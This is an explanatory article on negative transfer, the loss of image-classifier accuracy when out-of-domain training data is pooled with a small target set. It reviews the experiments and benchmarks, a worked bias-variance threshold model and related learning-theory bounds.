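# When More Training Images Lower Accuracy: Out-of-Domain Data and Negative Transfer in Image Classification

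## What does it mean for extra training images to hurt?

Image classification is the task of assigning a label, such as "dog" or "horse", to a picture. Most current classifiers are neural networks, functions whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A network learns the task from labelled example pictures, and more examples usually make it more accurate. This is most reliable when the new examples come from the same source as the pictures the classifier will be used on, but often they come from a different one. For example, someone who wants to recognise animals in photographs may have thirty labelled photographs and thousands of labelled sketches. Adding the sketches to the training set may raise accuracy on photographs, leave it unchanged, or lower it.

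When extra data lowers accuracy, researchers call it negative transfer. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, trace the idea to 2005 experiments by Rosenstein and colleagues, who concluded that "transfer learning may actually hinder performance if the tasks are too dissimilar".

### Training on pooled data

A domain is a set of images that share a source or style, such as photographs, sketches, or scans from one hospital. The target domain is the one the classifier is tested on, and training images from any other domain are out-of-domain. In the example above, photographs are the target domain and the sketches are out-of-domain. Distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the training and test data.

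Training adjusts the weights to make an average small. For each image, a loss function turns the mismatch between the network's prediction and the correct label into a number, near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. In pooled training, all the images go into one heap and the average runs over the whole heap, whatever the domain. With n target-domain images and m out-of-domain images, the quantity to minimise is

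L(h) = 1/(n + m) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where h is the classifier, ℓ the loss, and the sum covers all n + m pairs of an image xᵢ and its label yᵢ. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, use this objective to model a person who does not know that part of the dataset comes from elsewhere.

This procedure is called empirical risk minimization. "Risk" means the expected loss over every image the domain could produce, which nobody can compute, so the average loss over the available images is used instead. Plested and Gedeon (2022), in *Deep transfer learning for image classification*, explain that this average is close to the true risk when there are many varied examples, but that with few examples it is not, and the network overfits, fitting the quirks of those particular images. If all the images come from the target domain, the difference between the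 average and the true risk shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n + m), which is the usual argument for collecting more data.

That argument fails when sketches are added, because the average then estimates the loss on a mixture of photographs and sketches, which nobody in the example cares about. With 30 photographs and 300 sketches, the photographs make up one eleventh of the average, so reducing the mean loss on sketches lowers the average ten times as much as the same reduction on photographs.

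Pooling is simple but hard to beat. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 networks to compare it with eight algorithms designed for data from several domains. No algorithm beat plain pooling by more than one percentage point on average. They studied domain generalization, where training includes no images from the test domain, so their comparison does not settle what happens when some target images are present. It does explain why so many experiments on negative transfer start from pooled training.

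The measure of success is target error, the share of target-domain test images that the classifier gets wrong. The test images must have played no part in training. Accuracy is 100% minus target error.

### The definition of negative transfer

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, noticed that people used the term loosely and gave it a formal definition, which later surveys repeat. Let A be a learning algorithm, T the target-domain training data, S the extra data from another domain (the "source" data, in their vocabulary) and R the risk on the target domain. Negative transfer occurs when

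R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T)),

where ∅ means that the algorithm receives no source data. The left side minus the right side is the negative transfer gap, and a positive gap means harm. If R simply counts mistakes, the gap is a difference between two target errors. Suppose a network gets 40% of test photographs wrong after training on 30 photographs, and 44% wrong after training on the same 30 plus 300 sketches. The gap is four percentage points.

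Both sides of the comparison use the same method A because we might otherwise blame the sketches for a difference between methods. This could happen if we compared a network trained with the sketches to the best possible method for photographs alone.

Under this definition, whether extra images hurt also depends on the amount of target data. With no labelled photographs, a network trained without the sketches can only guess, and almost any extra data will beat guessing. With many photographs the baseline is strong, and Wang and colleagues expect even a slightly different source to hurt. Whether sketches hurt therefore depends on the network, the training procedure and the number of labelled photographs, n. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that the gap can't be calculated without labelled target images.

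The definition does not depend on how the images look. Wang and colleagues give an extreme case in which the source images have the same distribution as the target images but are labeled at random. Such data contain nothing useful to learn and will almost surely lower accuracy. Domains can differ in their images, in how the images relate to their labels, or in both. A sketch of a horse differs from a photograph of a horse only in the image, since the correct label for both is "horse".

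Any reported gap depends on the choice of baseline and is subject to chance. In some experiments, target error first falls as out-of-domain images are added and then rises again. If the error ends below its starting level, using all the extra images is worse than using fewer but still better than using none, so by the formal definition there is no negative transfer. Training the same network on different random samples also gives different errors, so a one-point gap from a single pair of runs means little. De Silva and colleagues average most of their results over ten runs and report 95% confidence intervals.

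The definition covers any way of using the source data, including pooling. A common alternative to pooling is to train a network on a large source dataset first (pretraining) and then continue training on the target images alone (fine-tuning). Negative transfer can happen here too. According to Plested and Gedeon, fine-tuning on a small target set changes the weights only a little, so unsuitable features from pretraining remain. Results for pooling may not hold for pretraining followed by fine-tuning, and vice versa.

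### Adding, replacing and removing images

Claims that out-of-domain images "hurt" rest on three kinds of experiment, and people often mix them up.

In an adding experiment, the target set stays fixed while the out-of-domain set grows. De Silva and colleagues draw, for instance, 30 photographs, add more and more sketches, and test only on photographs. Each larger batch of sketches contains the smaller one, so neighbouring points on the curve differ only by the newly added images. This design measures the negative transfer gap directly at every value of m. However, it measures only the net effect, so the curve does not separate the benefit of a larger training set from the possible harm of out-of-domain images. A result with 30 photographs also does not show what would happen with 3,000.

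In a replacing experiment, sketches replace photographs while the total number of training images stays fixed. Target error usually rises, but the loss of photographs alone could explain this, even if the sketches do no harm. The result shows only that a sketch is less useful for training than a photograph, which hardly anyone doubted. Still, this is the right experiment for someone who has a fixed labelling budget and can choose what to label.

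The two designs can lead to opposite conclusions about the same images. De Silva and colleagues used small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset as the target domain and added photographs from another dataset, ImageNet. Target error fell steadily as they added ImageNet photographs, but it fell faster when they added more CIFAR-10 photographs instead. The ImageNet photographs therefore helped compared with adding nothing, but they seem harmful compared with a CIFAR-10 training set of the same total size.

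A removing experiment trains on a large pool, deletes some of the images and trains again. It suits collections too large and mixed for anyone to assemble a clean target set first. If target error is lower without the sketches than with the full pool, the sketches were hurting, and the difference is a negative transfer gap with the rest of the pool as T. But deletion also shrinks the pool, so a careful experiment includes a control that deletes the same number of images at random. If deleting the sketches gives lower error than this control, that shows only that the sketches were less useful than the average image in the pool, which is what a replacing experiment tests.

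Removal experiments have other limits. A web collection seldom records which images are sketches, so the experimenter needs a rule for finding them, and the result applies only to the images that rule selects. Even if deleting a thousand sketches from a pool of millions makes no difference to accuracy, the same sketches might lower it in a training set with only 30 photographs.

### Two meanings of "OOD"

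The abbreviation OOD, for "out-of-distribution", often causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. De Silva and colleagues use it for the added training images. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, borrow set-ups and most of their datasets from De Silva and colleagues, but use the term for test images from a domain absent from the training set. They train on two domains and test on a third as they enlarge the training set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use the term the same way when they report "out-of-distribution accuracy".

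Both groups use "OOD" in the captions of curves in which error falls and then rises, but they count different images. De Silva and colleagues count the out-of-domain images in a training set that also contains target images. Zhang and colleagues count all the training images, none of which come from the test domain. Because they have no target-only baseline, they compare small training sets with large ones and cannot measure a negative transfer gap as defined above.

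### The benchmarks

A handful of datasets recur in these experiments. They differ a great deal in how strange the out-of-domain images are.

Rotated MNIST takes the 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits in MNIST, rotates them, and treats each angle as a domain. Experimenters can set the size of the shift by choosing the angle, which makes the dataset convenient but rather artificial.

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. Pairing neighbouring classes gives five two-class tasks, including bird against cat and ship against truck. In some experiments the out-of-domain images are rotated or blurred pictures of the same two classes. In others they come from a different pair, such as ships and trucks added to a bird-or-cat training set. The network has only two outputs, so the ships and trucks must be labelled "bird" or "cat". This is a much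 harsher test than adding sketches, because a truck labelled "cat" gives the network wrong information about cats, and large numbers of such images would very likely lower accuracy.

CINIC-10 is one of the milder cases. In *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) combined the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 ImageNet photographs, shrunk to the same size and sorted into the same ten classes. They warn that the two parts may not have the same distribution. The ImageNet part is noisier, and its deer class includes some cows and goats.

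Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) built PACS, introduced in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, because earlier benchmarks contained only photographs, and modern networks already handled much of the variation between cameras. PACS has 9,991 images in seven classes, such as dog, guitar and house, and is named for its four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. The running example pairs photographs with sketches because they are the least and most abstract of the four. DomainNet, from *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018), has about 0.6 million images in 345 classes and six domains: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photographs and sketches. Experimenters often use only some of the classes, so two results on PACS may concern different tasks. De Silva and colleagues use three PACS classes and, in their main DomainNet experiment,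 two classes, while Zhang and colleagues use four PACS classes and 40 DomainNet classes.

The most common version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Two companion test sets show the same kinds of object in other styles. ImageNet-Sketch has roughly 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 classes. ImageNet-R covers 200 of the classes with 30,000 "renditions", such as paintings, cartoons, toys and sculptures.

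CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images from the web, so that an image and its caption have similar embeddings (numerical vectors). CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing the picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest. It is relevant here both as a classifier whose training data researchers can vary and as a way to measure roughly how alike two images are, using the distance between their embeddings.

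LAION is a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of web images with their captions. The largest, LAION-5B, has more than five billion image-caption pairs, which LAION filtered by using CLIP to check that each caption roughly matched its image. The images have captions instead of class labels, and no field records whether an image is a photograph or a sketch.

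## What happens when out-of-domain images are added to a small target set?

De Silva and colleagues found that, on several benchmarks, the first out-of-domain images lowered target error, but adding more images from the same domain raised it again. They call this a non-monotonic curve. The effect of out-of-domain images can therefore depend on how many are added as well as on how similar they are to the target images. For example, adding sketches to a small set of photographs could lower the error on photographs at first, then raise it as more sketches are added.

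### How the experiments worked

In these experiments, the number of target images, n, stays fixed while the number of out-of-domain images, m, grows. De Silva and colleagues kept the classes in the same proportions and did not give the networks information about which domain each image came from. They plotted target error against m/n, so with n = 100, a ratio of 20 means 2,000 out-of-domain images. Most points on their curves average ten runs, but the 40-class experiments had only three.

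They used small convolutional networks, which detect local patterns by passing small filters over an image. SmallConv has three filter layers and about 120,000 weights. WRN-10-2 and WRN-16-4 are wide residual networks, in which the first number is the depth in layers and the second multiplies the number of filters per layer. Except in one test of pretraining, the networks learned only from the pooled training set. A network adjusts its weights after each batch of images, which held 128 images in the CIFAR-10 experiments. At a ratio of 20, only about six images per batch, on average, came from the target domain.

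The table lists the main experiments. Each error range runs from the lowest to the highest mark on the vertical axis of a published plot, so it is approximate. It covers all the curves in the plot, including control curves that add more target images.

| Target task | Added images | n | Largest m/n | Target errors (approx.) | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird or cat (CIFAR-10) | Rotated birds and cats | 100 | 30 | 24–40% | 50% |
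| Frog or horse (CIFAR-10) | Blurred frogs and horses | 100 | 20 | 18–36% | 50% |
| Five two-class tasks (CIFAR-10) | Images from another of the five tasks | 100 | 20 | 16–46% | 50% |
| Ten upright digits (MNIST) | Rotated digits | 100 | 20 | 8–20% | 90% |
| Dog, elephant or horse (PACS photographs) | Art, cartoons or sketches | 30 | 6 | 48–60% | 67% |
| Bird or plane (DomainNet photographs) | Sketches, clip art, paintings or quick drawings | 50 | 10 | 12–28% | 50% |
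| Ten classes (CIFAR-10) | ImageNet photographs | 100 | 20 | 60–78% | 90% |

The last two columns show that some of these networks did little better than guessing. A network that has learned so little can gain from almost any relevant image, so its error is more likely to fall at first than a competent classifier's.

### Rotated and blurred photographs

In the bird-or-cat experiment, the extra images were other CIFAR-10 photographs of birds and cats, all rotated by the same angle. De Silva and colleagues left out rotated copies of the 100 target images, so the added images showed new animals. For WRN-10-2, the angles were 0, 10, 30, 60 and 135 degrees. The 0-degree curve is a control because the images added there are just more target images.

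With small rotations, target error fell steadily as rotated images were added. With larger rotations, it fell and then rose. At 60 and 135 degrees, the error was higher with 2,000 rotated images than with some smaller number. All the errors on this plot, including the drop in the control curve, lie between about 24% and 40%, so the rise was probably well under 15 percentage points.

Negative transfer occurs when adding out-of-domain images raises error above its level without them, not just above the bottom of the dip. SmallConv shows this more clearly, since its error ended above its starting level when the added images were rotated by 135 degrees and outnumbered the upright ones by about 50 to 1. With 100 upright photographs of birds and cats, leaving out the 5,000 rotated ones would have given a lower error, and using a few of them would have lowered it further.

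The frog-or-horse experiment replaced rotation with Gaussian blur, which smears each pixel over its neighbours. The standard deviation of the blur was 0, 1, 2, 3 or 7. On a picture 32 pixels wide, a blur of 7 leaves little more than patches of colour. Lightly blurred images lowered target error however many were added, while heavily blurred ones lowered it at first and then raised it as more were added. Rotation produced the same pattern. In both experiments the dip appeared as the experimenters gradually increased the shift, which makes it hard to attribute the dip to a peculiarity of one dataset.

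### Images of other classes

A harsher test than rotation adds images of different classes, taken from another of the five two-class CIFAR-10 tasks (airplane or automobile, bird or cat, deer or dog, frog or horse, and ship or truck). De Silva and colleagues ran all 20 combinations of a target task and a different added task, and they present three as clear examples of the dip. In two of these, the target task is bird or cat, with deer and dogs added in one and ships and trucks in the other. In the third, the target task is airplane or automobile, and ships and trucks are added. The dip appeared with both SmallConv and WRN-10-2 in all three.

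The effect varies greatly between combinations. When birds and cats are added to a frog-or-horse training set, WRN-10-2's error ranges from about 18% to about 43%. The upper figure is not far from guessing, and it exceeds every error in the blur experiment, which used the same target task, network and n. In this case the extra images almost certainly made the network less accurate than training without them. When ships and trucks are added to airplanes and automobiles, the error stays between about 18% and 25%. The same plots include weighted training, which gives the two domains separate weights in the loss. The low end of each range may come from that method, so the width of each range is an upper limit on the rise in error from pooling.

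Extra classes that resemble the target classes seem to do less damage. When the task was to tell deer from dogs, error reached only about 34% with birds and cats added, against about 43% with airplanes and automobiles. A likely reason is that some of the extra images get the label of a class they resemble. If each two-class task keeps CIFAR-10's class order, a cat gets the label "dog" and a truck gets the label "automobile". But when the task was to tell birds from cats, adding deer and dogs took the error about as high as adding ships and trucks did.

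These combinations are the least realistic part of the study, since people rarely add trucks to a training set for cats on purpose. De Silva and colleagues justify the experiment by noting that objects within a category can differ widely or change over time, as laptops did between 1992 and 2022, but that change is milder than the one from cat to truck. The combinations show how much harm misleading extra labels can do, and they probably overstate the harm from adding sketches of the right animals.

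### Rotated digits and drawings

The rotation test was repeated on Rotated MNIST, which has ten classes and is a much easier task. The target set had ten upright images of each digit, and the added digits were rotated by between 15 and 45 degrees. As more rotated digits were added, SmallConv's error again fell steadily for small angles, but for larger angles it fell and then rose. This pattern already appeared at 30 degrees, an angle at which people can easily read the digits.

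The PACS experiment is closest to the running example of photographs and sketches. The task was to tell dogs, elephants and horses apart, with ten photographs of each, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. De Silva and colleagues added art, cartoons or sketches in separate experiments with WRN-16-4. They single out sketches, the style least like photographs, as the one that produced a dip followed by a rise.

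Adding sketches changed the error by a few percentage points at most in either direction. In a plot of the sketch experiment that also shows weighted training, all the errors lie between about 56% and 62%. The network was poor even without sketches, since random guessing gives an error of 67%. A few sketches lowered the error slightly, and more raised it slightly again. This is weak evidence about how sketches would affect a good classifier. Anyone who had to recognise horses from thirty photographs today would also start from a pretrained network.

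The curves were similar on a DomainNet task that the network handled better. The target set was 25 photographs each of birds and planes, the added images came from four other styles, and errors ranged from about 12% to 28%. De Silva and colleagues then tried a harder version with five photographs each of 40 kinds of animal, adding paintings, sketches or "quickdraw" images, which are very crude line drawings. Target error was non-monotonic for two of the three styles, but it was about 85%, compared with 97.5% for guessing. With three runs per point, this experiment adds less evidence than the two-class one.

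### ImageNet photographs added to CIFAR-10

Adding out-of-domain images does not always raise the error. The CINIC-10 experiment used a WRN-10-2 network and a target set of ten CIFAR-10 photographs from each of ten classes. Adding up to 2,000 ImageNet photographs steadily lowered the error on CIFAR-10, though more slowly than adding CIFAR-10 photographs did.

The error curves for added CIFAR-10 photographs and added ImageNet images both start near 78%. The CIFAR-10 curve ends near 60%, and the ImageNet curve ends above it. De Silva and colleagues compare the result to a simple mathematical model with two classes of points on a line, in which extra data from a slightly shifted source also lowers the error steadily.

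How well the network does with the target images alone may matter as much as the size of the shift. When m is twenty times n, the network learns mostly from ImageNet photographs. Error would rise above its starting level only if this network classified CIFAR-10 photographs worse than one trained on just 100 of them, spread over ten classes, which is very easy to beat. The same ImageNet images might raise error if the training set already had thousands of CIFAR-10 photographs per class, but the experiment kept n at 100 and did not test this.

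### What changes when there are more target images

To see how much the result depends on n, De Silva and colleagues varied both n and m for a few fixed pairs of domains. One pair was Rotated MNIST with added digits at 30 degrees, where n went from 10 to 100 images per digit and m went up to 200 per digit. Another was the 40-animal DomainNet task with added quickdraw images, where n went from 5 to 100 photographs per animal and m went up to 20 per animal.

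The dip in error showed up in both cases when target images were scarce. As n grew, the dip became shallower and in some cases disappeared. At the larger values of n, the out-of-domain images no longer helped, and error rose from the first ones added. This is probably because a network trained on few target images makes noisy predictions that almost any related images can stabilise, while a network trained on many target images already makes stable predictions. The result fits the expectation of Wang and colleagues that a strong baseline is easier to damage.

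The curves for different n cover different ratios of out-of-domain to target images, which limits the comparison. In the DomainNet experiment, 20 quickdraw images per animal is four times the target set when n is 5 but a fifth of it when n is 100. The curves for large n therefore show the effect of the first few added images, but not how far the error would climb with thousands of them. The comparison is fairer in the MNIST experiment, where even the largest n reaches a ratio of 2.

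In another experiment, De Silva and colleagues used birds or cats as the target, with n = 50, 100 or 200 target images, and added up to 1,000 images of ships and trucks. The curve was non-monotonic at all three sizes, but least clearly at n = 50. They attribute this to chance variation between runs, which is large when each run draws only 50 target images. A very small target set can therefore make a dip harder to detect, even though it can also produce one. They also argue that a dip could in principle occur with many target images if the task is hard enough that even a large set leaves more to learn, but they did not observe this in the experiments that varied n.

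### Three common fixes

In all these experiments, the person training the network does not know which images are out-of-domain, so they cannot delete those images or give them less weight. The natural alternative is to try standard techniques that make networks more accurate in general. De Silva and colleagues tested three of them in a single setting, a WRN-10-2 network trained on 100 target images of birds and cats plus up to 2,000 images of ships and trucks.

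The first was data augmentation, which creates varied copies of the training images. They padded the images, cropped them at random and flipped some left to right. This lowered the error overall, but the error still rose as they added images of ships and trucks. One would expect this, since a flipped truck labeled "cat" is as misleading as the original.

To test pretraining, they first trained the network on 14,000 ImageNet photographs of birds and cats. They then adjusted the final layer alone for 50 epochs (passes through the data) and the whole network for 50 more, at a lower learning rate. Error was again lower overall but still rose with m. They fine-tuned on the whole pooled set, including ships and trucks, because a user who can't tell the domains apart would have to use all of it. The result is therefore weak evidence about the more usual practice of pretraining on broad data and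 then fine-tuning on a small, clean target set. The setup is also slightly odd, since someone with 14,000 labelled photographs of birds and cats would not normally rely on 100.

De Silva and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) separately for every value of m, the number of out-of-domain images. They judged the settings on a validation set that contained only target images. This was a deliberately generous test, because in practice nobody could build such a set without knowing which images belong to the target domain. The error still went up with m. They conclude that the problem is guaranteed to occur in practice too, where the validation set would itself contain out-of-domain images.

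That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The tuned errors all lie between about 33% and 38%, whereas the same target and additions reached about 43% with the standard settings, so tuning seems to have flattened the rise in error a good deal without removing it. The experiment also tested all three fixes on the same extreme additions, whose labels are wrong for the task, and none of the fixes was designed to correct wrong labels. It does not show whether augmentation or pretraining would stop the rise caused by adding sketches of the right animals.

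### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Prospective Learning and Control* (De Silva, 2026), treats out-of-domain data as data from before the world changed and uses the non-monotonic curve as the starting point for a theory of learning under change. It presents the same image experiments with the same numbers of images and runs, so it restates the earlier results rather than replicating them.

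*The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), from another group, mixes real and synthetic training images and bears on the question less directly. Networks that also had real images tended to reach their best test accuracy with fewer synthetic images, and large networks gained only a little from synthetic images. A dip in the error curve would put the best accuracy at a moderate amount of extra data. However, the best mix, 60 to 80 real images per 100 synthetic ones, comes from runs that held the number of synthetic images constant and varied the number of real ones. This is the reverse of fixing n and raising m, so it cannot show whether adding synthetic images began to lower accuracy.

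A medical example shows clearer harm. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026), the target domain was NLBSD, a dataset of breast X-rays. Adding one outside dataset to the NLBSD training images lowered performance on NLBSD, and adding two lowered it further. At a fixed decision threshold, the network trained on NLBSD alone caught about 66% of the positive cases, while the networks trained on mixtures caught 53% to 55%, with a similar rate of correct negatives. In a screening programme, that would mean missing about one more of every eight positive cases.

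This is negative transfer on real images, in a setting where people would sensibly want to pool data. The experiment cannot confirm or rule out a dip, because it added whole datasets at a time and would have missed any benefit from the first hundred outside scans. The outside data also contained a larger share of abnormal scans than the target data, so adding it changed more than the images' appearance.

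Outside image classification, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise malicious phone apps from the permissions they request, using each of two datasets in turn as the target. On one dataset, adding the other to the training data lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 6.3 percentage points compared with training on the target alone, and the confidence intervals for every classifier excluded zero. With the roles swapped, the loss was under 0.2 points. Target-only accuracy was about 97% on the dataset with the smaller loss and about 91% on the other. So high target-only accuracy does not by itself make a target easy to damage, and harm in one direction does not imply similar harm in the other.

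## Why can a few out-of-domain images help and many hurt?

Statistics has a standard explanation for why error first falls and then rises as sketches are added to a small set of photographs. The sketches make the trained classifier depend less on which thirty photographs happened to be in the training set, which lowers its error. They also move the classifier towards whatever works best on the mixture, which raises its error when that differs from what works best on photographs. The first effect is larger when there are only a few sketches, and the second when there are very many. De Silva and colleagues show this in a problem simple enough to solve by hand, where each "image" is a single number.

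### A classifier with one threshold

Suppose we want to tell night scenes from day scenes using one brightness reading. In the target domain, the readings for class 0 (night) are Gaussian with mean −μ, and those for class 1 (day) are Gaussian with mean μ, both with standard deviation σ. The out-of-domain readings come from a second camera that records everything Δ units too bright, so its class means are −μ + Δ and μ + Δ.

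The classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant, which in this case averages the training readings of each class, puts a threshold halfway between the two averages, and assigns everything above it to class 1. By symmetry, the best threshold for the target domain is 0. As in pooled training, the classifier trains on n target readings and m out-of-domain readings, half of them from each class, with no record of which camera took each reading.

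The class-1 average mixes n/2 readings centred on μ with m/2 readings centred on μ + Δ, so its expected value is μ + mΔ/(n + m). For class 0 the expected value is −μ + mΔ/(n + m). Halfway between them, the two μ terms cancel, and the threshold lands on average at

b = mΔ/(n + m).

This is the bias, the average distance between the learned threshold and the best one. Each class average also varies from one random training set to the next. It rests on (n + m)/2 independent readings of variance σ², so its variance is 2σ²/(n + m). The threshold is half the sum of two such averages, so its variance is a quarter of their combined variance:

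v = σ²/(n + m).

As m grows, the bias climbs from 0 towards Δ and the variance shrinks towards 0.

The target error follows from these two quantities. The classifier gets a class-1 test reading x wrong when x falls below the threshold. The difference between x and the threshold is itself Gaussian, with mean μ − b and variance σ² + v. Write s for the square root of σ² + v, and Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The chance of a mistake is then Φ((b − μ)/s) for class 1 and, by the same argument, Φ((−b − μ)/s) for class 0. Each class makes up half of the test readings, so the expected target error is

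e = ½ [Φ((b − μ)/s) + Φ((−b − μ)/s)].

De Silva and colleagues give this formula for σ = 1. For any other σ, dividing μ and Δ by σ in their version gives the same result. The table uses their main example, with μ = 5, σ = 10, Δ = 1.6 and n = 100.

| Out-of-domain readings (m) | Bias | Variance | Bias² + variance | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30.941% |
| 28 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 30.933% |
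| 64 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 30.941% |
| 200 | 1.07 | 0.33 | 1.47 | 30.982% |
| No limit | 1.60 | 0 | 2.56 | 31.078% |

The dip in error is very small. With 28 out-of-domain readings, the classifier makes about 8 fewer mistakes per 100,000 test readings than with none. With 200 it makes about 41 more, and even an unlimited number raises the error by only 0.14 percentage points. De Silva and colleagues mark the lowest point of the curve at m = 28, while the formula gives a minimum near m = 24, but the curve is so flat there that the two error rates differ by only about one mistake in a million.

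The effect is small because 100 target readings alone bring the classifier within 0.09 points of the lowest possible error, 30.854%, which a threshold of exactly 0 would give. De Silva and colleagues use the example to prove that a dip followed by negative transfer can occur. The proof does not depend on the dip's size, and the example is little help in predicting how large a dip a neural network would show.

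### When the dip appears

Near the best threshold, which is 0, error grows with the square of the threshold's distance from 0. The target error above its minimum is therefore almost exactly proportional to the squared bias plus the variance, so the last two columns of the table rise and fall together. De Silva and colleagues plot the two parts separately for Δ = 1.8. The variance drops early, and the squared bias becomes the larger part later.

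A few out-of-domain readings can help and many can hurt because variance and squared bias change at different rates. While m is small compared with n, doubling the number of out-of-domain readings roughly doubles the reduction in variance but quadruples the squared bias. The first few readings therefore add little squared bias compared with the variance they remove.

Setting the sum equal to its value at m = 0 shows where negative transfer begins. It begins once

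m > σ²/(Δ² − σ²/n),

provided that Δ² is larger than σ²/n. If it is smaller, no amount of out-of-domain data hurts. The quantity σ²/n is the variance of a threshold learned from target data alone, so extra data can do harm only if the shift is large compared with the uncertainty that the target data leaves. In the example, σ²/n is 1 and Δ² is 2.56, and harm sets in after about 64 out-of-domain readings.

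With n = 100 and σ = 10, adding out-of-domain readings visibly lowers the error and then raises it above its starting level only when the shift is moderate. If the shift is below about 0.7, the error keeps falling however many out-of-domain readings are added. Between 0.7 and 1, it falls and then rises, but stays below its starting level. Between 1 and about 7, it falls and then rises above that level. Above about 7, the ideal number of out-of-domain readings is less than one, so the error rises from the start.

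This pattern also needs a target set that is small, but not too small. At the example's shift of 1.6, a training set of 39 or fewer target readings is so noisy that out-of-domain data can't make it worse. With 50 target readings, harm begins after about 179 out-of-domain ones, and with 1,000 it begins after about 41. The depth of the dip shrinks in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of target readings. At n = 1,000 the dip is less than one mistake per million, too small to see on a plot. This fits the experiments in which De Silva and colleagues varied n.

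Their own, more general explanation is that a dip is likely when the algorithm has too few target examples to get close to the lowest achievable error, provided the out-of-domain data is similar enough to the target data to be useful at first. In their example of a hard problem with many target examples, μ = 6 and σ = 16, so even the best possible threshold gets about 35% of readings wrong, and the curve still dips at n = 500.

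The condition for harm does not depend on μ, the distance between the classes. That distance affects how much the error changes, but the turning point depends on σ, n and Δ. If the training set already gives an accurate estimate of the threshold, out-of-domain images have little room to lower the error, even when the task is hard because the classes overlap heavily.

The image experiments broadly agree with this account, which is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since any benefit that runs out combined with any harm that keeps growing would produce the same curves. De Silva and colleagues measured bias and variance only in the one-dimensional problem, not in their networks.

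### Why the best-known bound misses it

Long before these experiments, learning theory had a result about training on two domains at once. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the target error of a two-class classifier trained on a mixture. For pooled training, and with the difference between the domains known exactly, their bound takes this form: with probability at least 1 − δ,

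target error ≤ e\* + 4 √[(2d log(2(n + m + 1)) + 2 log(8/δ)) / (n + m)] + (2m/(n + m)) · (½D + λ).

Here e\* is the lowest target error that any classifier in the chosen family can reach, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible that family is (2 in the threshold example). The square-root term accounts for the error that can come from training on a finite sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The last term accounts for the error that out-of-domain images can add, and it grows with their share of the training set.

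D is the divergence between the domains. Any two classifiers from the family disagree on some fraction of target images and some fraction of out-of-domain images, and D is twice the largest gap between those fractions over all pairs. If D is small, a classifier that matches a good one on sketches must nearly match it on photographs too, so learning from sketches is safe. The remaining quantity, λ, is the lowest total error on the two domains that any single classifier in the family can achieve. When λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both.

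Ben-David and colleagues also use a simpler divergence, based on how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart. It is 0 if no classifier in the family can do better than chance and 2 if one can separate them perfectly. Estimating it requires images from each domain but no class labels. They tested an approximation of it on Amazon product reviews by training a linear classifier to distinguish, for example, book reviews from clothing reviews. The easier the domains were to separate, the more accuracy a sentiment classifier lost when moved from one to the other. So the divergence is useful for ranking domains, though it is harder to use within the bound.

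In the threshold example, the bound at 95% confidence is about 2.55 with no out-of-domain data, which rules out nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The square-root term alone contributes 2.24, about 2,500 times the true gap between the trained classifier and the best one. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged that their own review data was far too small for the bound to give meaningful numbers.

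The bound has the wrong shape as well as the wrong size. It rises to about 2.6 at m = 28, where the true error is near its lowest, and drops below 2.2 by m = 2,000, where the true error is well above its starting level. Different values of n, Δ or the confidence level would not produce a dip. The shift is squared in the true error, so the penalty from the first few out-of-domain readings is very small. In the bound the shift is not squared, so the penalty grows at its full rate from the first reading, while the square-root term shrinks slowly. The sum of these two terms can fall throughout, or rise and then fall, but it cannot fall and then rise. With a large shift and a large target set, the bound starts to fall only at a very large m, which is probably why De Silva and colleagues found the bound and the true error rising together in such cases.

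The term λ is also odd. In the example it is about 0.62, nearly all of which comes from the ordinary overlap between the two classes, roughly 0.31 in each domain. It would be almost as large with no shift at all, so the bound includes a penalty for adding data even when that data comes from the target domain.

The theorem still holds, but it must cover every pair of domains, and guarantees that general are usually loose. We can't use it to determine how many sketches can be added before accuracy falls.

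### From one threshold to many parameters

The toy model has one adjustable number and even SmallConv has about 120,000. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, give a formula that shows why this could matter. The task is to estimate a list of d averages at once from n target samples and m samples of "surrogate" data, their name for out-of-domain or synthetic data. With noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, pooling gives an expected squared error of

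(m/(n + m))² · S + d/(n + m),

where S is the squared distance between the true target averages and the surrogate ones. This is the sum from the threshold example with d in place of σ². The variance is d times as large, so if S stays the same there is far more noise for the extra data to remove, and the dip can be much deeper. That may be part of the reason why networks show changes of whole percentage points where the toy model shows thousandths. In practice S would probably grow with d too, so the formula does not settle how deep the dip should be. Jain and colleagues also saw the predicted harm in a neural network that judged movie reviews, whose performance could get worse as they pooled in more reviews from a second website.

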